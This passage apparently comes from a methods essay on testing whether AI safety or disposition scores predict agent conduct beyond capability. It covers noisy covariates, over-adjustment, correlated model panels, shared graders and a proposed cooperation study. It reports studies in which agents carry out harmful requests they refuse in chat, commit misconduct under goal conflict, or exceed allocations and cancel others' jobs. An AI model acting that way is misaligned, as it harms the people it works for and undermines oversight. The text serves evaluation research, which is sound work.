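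A direct test would combine the two halves of the study. Researchers would estimate each model's propensity on one set of questions without special instructions. They would then put that estimate and the band for each new question into the formula, which was designed for this purpose, and check whether the forecasts were more accurate than those from capability alone.

### Questionnaires and the conduct of agents

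Many disposition scores come from asking a model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that we can't infer how agents behave from such answers unless two assumptions hold. Answers from a bare model must carry over to the same model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a running stream of information. Behaviour must also carry over from one real situation to another. They focus on the scaffold, which they think researchers have neglected.

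An agent has to notice facts that a questionnaire would spell out. It isn't limited to a few listed options, and it can combine steps that each look harmless into a harmful course of action. It sees the result of each step and adjusts, and the scaffold may prompt it to plan or remind it of earlier work. Given all these differences, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think a model's short answer to a short description is unlikely to match what it does as an agent.

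Their empirical evidence is uneven. They cite studies in which small changes in wording changed models' answers, which is a serious problem for any questionnaire because an unreliable score can't predict much. They also cite large gains in accuracy when models get tools, but those are gains in capability and have little to do with whether disposition carries over. The most relevant evidence is that models that usually refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry out the same requests when acting as agents.

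Even that doesn't settle whether questionnaires have incremental validity, because inaccurate answers can still rank models correctly. Suppose three models say they would break a rule in 1%, 2% and 3% of cases, but as agents they break it in 10%, 20% and 30%. Their answers greatly understate the danger but rank the models perfectly. A developer could use that ranking to choose between the models, but would need the actual rate to decide whether one is safe enough to release. Wang and colleagues' correlation of .72 between what models did as agents and what they wrote in conversation is modestly encouraging. But in both tests the models responded to requests and weren't asked to describe themselves.

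Researchers who compare self-descriptions with behaviour across models find very low correlations. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 27,803 records of agents at work, from 80 models, and derived six traits from what the agents did and how they wrote. The average absolute correlation between these traits and the models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire was .11. Self-reported conscientiousness correlated .12 with how regularly an agent stated a plan, compared with about .30 for matched traits and behaviour in people.

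Questionnaires may predict models' behaviour poorly because they were written for humans. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote one about things that language models do, such as refusing too much or adding unwanted disclaimers. The models answered consistently, but their answers correlated only .09 on average with human ratings of their behaviour. The exception was wordiness, at .40.

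Contreras also found that self-descriptions of one trait, responsiveness, agreed better with other language models' judgements (.53) than with people's (.18). A study that used only a language model as its judge would have reported a respectable validity coefficient for this trait.

The Big Five traits are also very broad. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) relied on general measures of this kind and found that models' self-reported traits did not consistently predict their behaviour in tasks. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) tests whether the breadth of the measures explains that result. It compares the Big Five with questions about specific intended actions, which predict human behaviour better (about .47). It also varies whether the model answers the questions in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one. The separate conversation is the one that matters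 to a developer, because in a shared one the model may just be staying consistent with what it has already written.

None of these comparisons adjusts for capability, but the correlations are so low that adjusting would rarely make the questionnaires much better predictors of conduct. A score that correlates .11 with conduct and is unrelated to capability adds about .01 to R². A larger gain would require suppression.

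Traits measured from behaviour do better, though it is unclear how much they add beyond capability. In Zhao and colleagues' data, agents that stated their plans more regularly succeeded more often (r = .38). But newer models, which are generally more capable, also planned more (r = .42). If capability correlated .60 with success, as it did in Wang and colleagues' panel, a correlation of .63 between capability and planning would fully explain the .38 correlation. The planning and success data also came from the same records, so the correlation doesn't yet show that planning predicts later behaviour.

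Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young would rather test agents in realistic settings with real opportunities to misbehave. They also suggest trying each test on models deliberately trained to have a known fault. A test that can't pick those models out isn't measuring the fault. Passing would show that a test can detect a strong, planted disposition, but not that it can rank ordinary models.

Researchers need to test scores against behaviour in actual use, although this is the hardest criterion to obtain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It describes medical models that did well on benchmarks but gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions.

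*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses real conversations as its criterion. It simulates how people will use a new model, counts 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the simulation, and compares the rates with those found after release, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The simulation is closer to a work sample than to a personality test. The paper tests whether its forecasts are more accurate than two baselines, the previous model's rates and the results of a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Neither baseline is a capability score, but the previous model's record is probably a more natural comparison for a developer about to release one new model. GPT-5 graded both the simulated and the real conversations, so a forecast could look accurate partly because GPT-5 made the same mistakes in both.

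## How adjusting for capability can mislead, and what a sound study needs

Researchers adjust for capability to avoid mistaking a capability test for a measure of disposition. The adjustment often removes too little of capability's influence, because capability scores are imperfect measures. In other cases it also removes part of the disposition's own effect. Small panels, related models and shared graders can also create false gains in prediction or hide real ones.

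### Noise in the capability score

Any random error in a covariate, the variable being adjusted for, weakens the adjustment. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, describe a summer when more people die in swimming pools on days when ice cream sells well. Hot weather causes both, so adjusting for temperature should remove the correlation. In their simulated data for 120 days, this left a partial correlation of −.02.

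They then adjusted for people's ratings of how hot it felt. The ratings had a reliability of .40, so only 40% of their variance reflected the real temperature. The correlation between ice cream sales and deaths fell only from .49 to .33, because two days with the same rating can differ in real heat, and sales tend to be higher on the hotter day. When Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times, ice cream sales appeared to improve the prediction of deaths in 92% of the runs.

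They also calculated how often this would happen in more typical studies, using a 5% significance level. In the table, the covariate fully explains the link between predictor and outcome, so every significant increment is false. The second column gives the covariate's true correlation with both the predictor and the outcome.

| Sample size | True correlation | False increments, reliability .40 | False increments, reliability .80 |
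|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | .60 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | .50 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | .40 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | .30 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | .20 | 76% | 25% |

A larger sample makes the problem worse, because it makes any leftover correlation statistically significant. Errors are most common when reliability is roughly .30 to .70, because scores with almost no reliability don't correlate with anything, and the adjustment works when reliability is almost perfect.

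Now suppose that AI agents' true capability correlates .70 with their conduct and that their disposition has no effect on it. The capability score has a reliability of .70, and the "safety" benchmark is a second capability test with a reliability of .60. Each score's correlation with true capability is the square root of its reliability, which is .84 for the capability score and .77 for the safety score. Conduct therefore correlates .70 × .84 = .59 with the capability score and .70 × .77 = .54 with the safety score, and the two scores correlate .84 × .77 = .65 with each other.

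If the safety score were related to conduct only through the capability score, its validity would be .59 × .65 = .38. Its actual validity is .16 higher, so its partial correlation with conduct, controlling for capability, is .26, and adding it to the capability score raises R from .59 to .62. A researcher with 20 models would find a significant increment about 19% of the time, and one with 100 models about 75%.

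The forecasts in this example do improve, and a developer could use them. But the improvement shouldn't be credited to a disposition, because any other capability test with a reliability of .60 would have added just as much. Researchers can easily check for this problem by leaving one capability benchmark out of the capability score and entering it in place of the safety score. If that benchmark improves the forecasts about as much as the safety score does, the safety score is probably adding only capability that the capability score missed.

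Real capability scores contain little random error from the choice of questions. Wang and colleagues compared halves of MMLU and found a reliability of .96. But each benchmark also measures things the others don't. The 12 capability benchmarks that Ren and colleagues used correlated .675 with one another on average, so a single benchmark has a reliability of only about .68 as a measure of what they all share. Averaging two would raise that to about .81, and averaging all 12 to about .96.

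The simplest remedy is therefore to use several capability measures. If researchers averaged four scores like the one in the example, and the scores had independent errors, reliability would rise from .70 to .90 and the false partial correlation would fall from .26 to about .10. However, a single reliability figure may not apply to every model in a panel. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates models' capability from their results on many benchmarks and finds that the error in these estimates varies considerably across models.

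Westfall and Yarkoni's remedy is a latent-variable model, which estimates measurement error from how well several measures of the same thing agree and allows for it in the prediction. They tried it on data from 604 adults who had taken two personality questionnaires, both measuring extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. Theorists regard the two versions of each trait as the same. In ordinary regressions, both versions of a trait often seemed to contribute separately to predicting behaviours such as borrowing money or yelling at strangers, but they almost never did in the latent-variable model.

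Calculating a latent score first and then adjusting for it as if it were exact still leaves bias. The 2026 paper *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates* simulated this shortcut under difficult conditions, with weak measures and strong confounding. The bias was about .12 with either 1,000 or 5,000 cases. Correcting for the error in the latent score reduced it to .02 with 1,000 cases and .01 with 5,000.

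Panels of AI models are usually too small for a full latent-variable model, but researchers can still calculate how unreliable the capability score would have to be to explain away their result. In the notation of the earlier formula, the increment disappears when the reliability equals AX / D. If capability has a validity of .60 (A), the safety score has a validity of .45 (D), and the two correlate .50 (X), the increment disappears at a reliability of .30 / .45, or .67.

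Westfall and Yarkoni similarly checked whether honesty-humility scores predict illegal drug use beyond five broad personality traits. The scores did so only if the questionnaires had a reliability of at least .78, but the estimated reliabilities averaged .74.

Noise in the capability score does no harm when capability is unrelated to the criterion. In Wang and colleagues' panel, capability correlated only .08 with refusing harmful requests, so such noise is not a plausible explanation for AgentHarm's adjusted correlation of .72.

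### A capability score that leaves something out

A very reliable test can still be an incomplete covariate. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and reasoning, but an agent also needs to choose tools, keep track of a long task and recover from mistakes. If a safety benchmark tests models as agents, its score may reflect some of these skills, and adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores won't fully remove their effect.

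Suppose the ability to act as an agent drives conduct, and an exam score with almost no random error correlates .84 with that ability. If the rest of the exam score is unrelated to either conduct or the safety score, the same arithmetic again gives a false partial correlation of .26, and adding more exam questions would not reduce it.

A general score from many benchmarks may not solve this problem either. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the dominant factor in a large set of results seemed mostly to reflect model size. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences several separate capabilities, which then produce the benchmark scores, with some measurement error. It predicted results on new benchmarks better than an existing method based on principal components.

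Researchers should measure capability in the setting where they measure conduct. Wang and colleagues tried a test of tool use but found it rewarded strict syntax. A better covariate might be success on a harmless version of the criterion task. If the criterion is whether an agent deletes protected files to free up disk space, the same agents could first free up space on a disk with no protected files. CooperBench used a similar comparison, giving a single agent the same work that it later gave to a pair.

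### Adjusting for too much

Adjusting for capability is right by definition when the question is whether a safety score improves a forecast based on capability. The adjustment can mislead people who want to know something else, such as whether a disposition affects conduct or what would happen if a developer changed that disposition.

Capability may be a cause of the disposition. More capable models might follow safety rules more willingly because they understand what the rules are for. Suppose that this willingness correlates .90 with capability and .70 with conduct, and that nothing else directly affects conduct. Suppose also that a safety score measures willingness with a reliability of .60, while the capability score has no measurement error. The safety score's partial correlation with conduct is then only .19, and adding it to the capability score raises R from .63 to .65. The fake safety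 score in the earlier example had a larger partial correlation, .26, even though disposition had no effect there. The size of an adjusted correlation therefore can't show by itself whether a disposition matters.

A disposition can also affect outcomes through capability. An agent that habitually checks its work may get better capability scores and cause fewer accidents. Adjusting for those scores would hide part of the benefit of checking.

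Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show in *Not always towards the null* that this kind of over-adjustment can inflate or reverse an effect, although epidemiologists often assume it only shrinks one. In their simulated example, women with more education have a breast cancer risk 2 percentage points higher than other women. Education makes smoking less likely, which lowers the risk, but its other effects raise it. Adjusting for smoking removes the protective effect of smoking less, so the difference grows to 13 points.

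Something similar could happen with caution in agents. Suppose an extra standard deviation of caution directly reduces accidents by .40 standard deviations. It also makes the agent .30 standard deviations less effective, because the agent abandons difficult steps. Each standard deviation of lost effectiveness increases accidents by .50 standard deviations, so the net reduction in accidents is .40 − (.30 × .50) = .25. An analyst who adjusted for effectiveness would report .40, and a developer who relied on that figure would overestimate how much extra caution reduces accidents.

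*Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* argues that researchers should propose and defend a causal structure before choosing what to adjust for, and notes that they rarely do this in print. Researchers studying AI models could at least report the correlation with and without the adjustment. They can also run experiments, which psychologists can't easily do with personality. For example, a developer can train two copies of a model to differ in caution and compare how they behave.

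### Dispositions that matter only in capable models

The usual regression equation adds the effects of capability and disposition. That is often unrealistic for harm, because a model disposed to sabotage a server does no damage if it can't find the password. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, instead calculates expected harm by multiplying the share of harmful requests a model complies with by the severity of its answers when it complies. It also reports the two numbers separately, because a model that nearly always complies but gives weak answers can have the same expected harm as one that rarely complies but gives dangerous answers.

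Suppose a panel has equal numbers of weak and capable models, and half of each group is badly disposed. The capable, badly disposed models do harm on 40% of tasks, and the others never do. An additive equation underestimates the rate for the capable, badly disposed models at 30%. It predicts −10% for the weak, well-disposed models and 10% for each of the other two groups. In a panel of only weak models, disposition would seem to have no effect.

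The remedy is to add the product of capability and disposition as a term in the equation, although panels are often too small to estimate its effect well. Whether the effect of disposition varies with capability also depends on the scale. Suppose that bad disposition raises the rate of harm from 1% to 2% in weak models and from 20% to 33% in capable ones. In percentage points, the effect is 13 times as large in capable models, but the odds of harm roughly double in both groups. Researchers should choose the scale in advance to suit the decision. Somebody estimating total damage probably needs percentage points.

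Another option is to compare each model with itself. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces and varied 12 features, such as whether the model's goals conflicted with those of the people it worked for. Changing a feature doesn't change the model's capability, so the feature's effect on misconduct needs no adjustment for capability. They also compared the effects across four levels of capability. More capable models tended to respond more strongly to goal conflict, but individual models varied a lot, and the researchers were less confident in this trend than in their results for individual models.

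### Too few models, and too many relatives

A study with one covariate and a 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation r if the number of independent models is about

n = 4 + (2.80 / z)², where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = .30, z is .31 and n is 86. With 19 models, about the number in Wang and colleagues' comparisons, the smallest partial correlation a study could detect this reliably is .62. The partial correlation for integrity tests is .48 in Schmidt and Hunter's figures, and a study of 19 models would have only about an even chance of detecting one that large.

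A study needs still more cases to allow for measurement error in the covariate. In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations with a strong covariate, detecting a partial correlation of .30 took about 80 cases when the covariate was measured without error, 180 at a reliability of .80, and 1,200 at .40.

AI models are also not independent data points. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) trained 20 variants of one small Qwen model on different data and settings, then compared their answers to about 15,000 questions. The correlations between variants ranged from .85 to .94. A researcher who counted the variants as 20 separate models would have little more information than one model provides.

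Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to prompts written from the same template, and it works for models from the same developer too:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of models per developer and ρ is the correlation between models from the same developer. With 40 models, five from each of eight developers, and a ρ of .50, the design effect is 3, so the panel provides about as much information about an average as 13 independent models. The loss is smaller for a correlation, because it depends on both variables clustering by developer. If ρ is .50 for each variable, the formula uses .50 × .50 = .25 instead, and the 40 models provide as much information as about 20 independent ones. Detecting a partial correlation of .30 would then take about 172 models from about 35 developers.

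Researchers can allow for this clustering by resampling developers instead of models. They draw eight developers at random from the original eight, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. They include all the models from each developer drawn, recalculate the partial correlation, and repeat the process many times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. If it is much wider than the interval from resampling individual models, the result probably depends on a few developers.

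This method is unreliable when there are few developers. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) had only six families of algorithms, so it left out one family at a time instead of resampling families. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) held out a whole family of models when estimating full benchmark scores from a small sample of questions. Its preferred method still did best on new families, but its lead over some other methods was no longer clear.

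Grouping models by developer doesn't capture every similarity between them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or architecture, but also between accurate models from different companies. When one Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they chose the same answer almost every time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

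Researchers could check for hidden relationships between models before choosing a panel. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a family tree of 305 models from their behaviour alone, and the tree consistently grouped models from the same family.

### Studying only the leading models

A panel of leading models has a narrow range of capability. As in personnel selection, this lowers capability's correlation with the criterion, which can make a disposition score look more useful. In the earlier example, an independent safety benchmark raised R from .60 to .67. If the standard deviation of capability were 40% smaller, capability alone would have an R of .41, and adding the benchmark would raise it to .53. The gain would be .12 instead of .07, with the same benchmark and the same model dispositions.

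This is fine if the developer is choosing only among leading models, but it is an error to quote the gain for models in general.

Selection can also create a correlation between unrelated traits. Suppose that capability and safety are unrelated and normally distributed, but researchers study only the 10% of models with the highest combined scores. A less capable model can get into that group only by being very safe, so the correlation within the group is about −.71. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a real case involving capability benchmarks. In a sample of 188 models that over-represented well-known ones, 6 of 15 pairs of benchmarks had clear negative correlations, but all 15 correlations were positive among the full 4,576 models on the leaderboard.

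### Shared formats and graders

A safety score and a criterion may correlate because researchers collected them in the same way. If the same language model grades both and is lenient towards certain models, those models will score higher on both. If this leniency accounts for 30% of the variance in each score, the two scores will correlate .30 even if the qualities they are meant to measure are unrelated. Adjusting for a multiple-choice capability test won't remove this correlation, because the grader didn't score that test.

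Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the grader's. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own developer. A model that grades safety could be biased in similar ways.

A shared format causes the same problem. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same scoring format ranked models alike. The best protection is a criterion that needs no grader, such as whether a file still exists. Where a grader is unavoidable, researchers can use models from different developers to grade the predictor and the criterion, and have people check a sample. They can also measure each quality by two methods. If the correlation appears only when predictor and criterion share a method, it probably comes from the method.

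### A design for testing a cooperation score

Affonso says researchers still need to test whether behaviour in games carries over to settings with real stakes. Kumar and colleagues came closest to doing this with their science teams, but did not test their forecasts on new models. Suppose researchers want to know whether a cooperation score predicts how agents behave when they share a company's computers. The following study would avoid most of the errors described above.

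Each model plays simple games with scripted partners, some generous and some selfish, as in part of the experiment by Huynh and colleagues. The score is how much more the model gives up when its contribution can help the group than when it can't, so a model that contributes the same amount either way scores zero. The games should be easy enough for a weak model to follow. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote deliberately easy questions for the same reason.

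The researchers should vary the wording and the stakes. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that changing the scale of the payoffs, which makes no difference in standard game theory, changed how often models cooperated. The researchers can then estimate the score's reliability by comparing scores on one half of the versions with scores on the other.

A reasonable target would be a panel of 90 models, three from each of 30 developers, with no two derived from the same base model. If both variables have an intraclass correlation of .50 within developers, the panel would provide about as much information as 60 independent models and could reliably detect a partial correlation of about .36. The models should vary widely in capability. Finding 30 suitable developers may be the hardest part, and a smaller panel could reliably detect only larger increments.

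**Capability.** The researchers combine at least four measures, covering knowledge, reasoning, coding and long tasks with tools. They also measure how well each model does the criterion task without sharing the computers. They leave one more capability benchmark out of the combined score to serve as the decoy.

For several weeks, agents do ordinary data analysis in mixed teams on a shared cluster. Each agent has an allocation of computing time but can exceed it or cancel other agents' jobs. The criterion is the share of working sessions in which an agent does neither, according to the cluster's logs.

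If agents almost never misbehave, researchers will have to make the task more tempting, which can bias the results. Järviniemi and colleagues had this problem. If researchers keep adjusting one scenario until one model misbehaves, some of that misbehaviour is due to luck, and it will probably decline after any further change. They therefore tested their adjustments on randomly chosen models and versions of each scenario. The same precaution would work here, using models outside the panel.

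In a sound study, the researchers publish a timestamped analysis plan before collecting any data on the criterion. Wang and colleagues wrote down their plans before each stage, but nobody could verify the dates, so they called their results exploratory. The plan specifies how to score unusable answers and names one main test, the partial correlation between cooperation and the criterion after adjusting for capability. This test uses one row of data per model, and its confidence interval is calculated by resampling developers. Secondary analyses leave out one developer at a time, repeat the test with assumed reliabilities for the capability score from .70 to 1, and add the product of cooperation and capability as a predictor.

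**Later models.** The researchers then freeze both equations, one with capability alone and one with cooperation added, and use them to forecast the conduct of the next 30 models released, including some from developers outside the original panel. The cooperation score passes if it improves these forecasts, and improves them more than the decoy does.

The researchers should also commit in advance to what would count against the score. One possible threshold is a partial correlation of .36, the value for conscientiousness tests in Schmidt and Hunter's figures. If the whole interval for the score's partial correlation lies below .36, the score adds less than conscientiousness was once thought to add for people. If the true partial correlation is zero, this design has about an 80% chance of producing that result. The score also fails if it doesn't improve the forecasts for later models, even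 if the original increment was significant. An interval that includes both zero and .36 would leave the question open, and the researchers would need more developers rather than another way of scoring the games.
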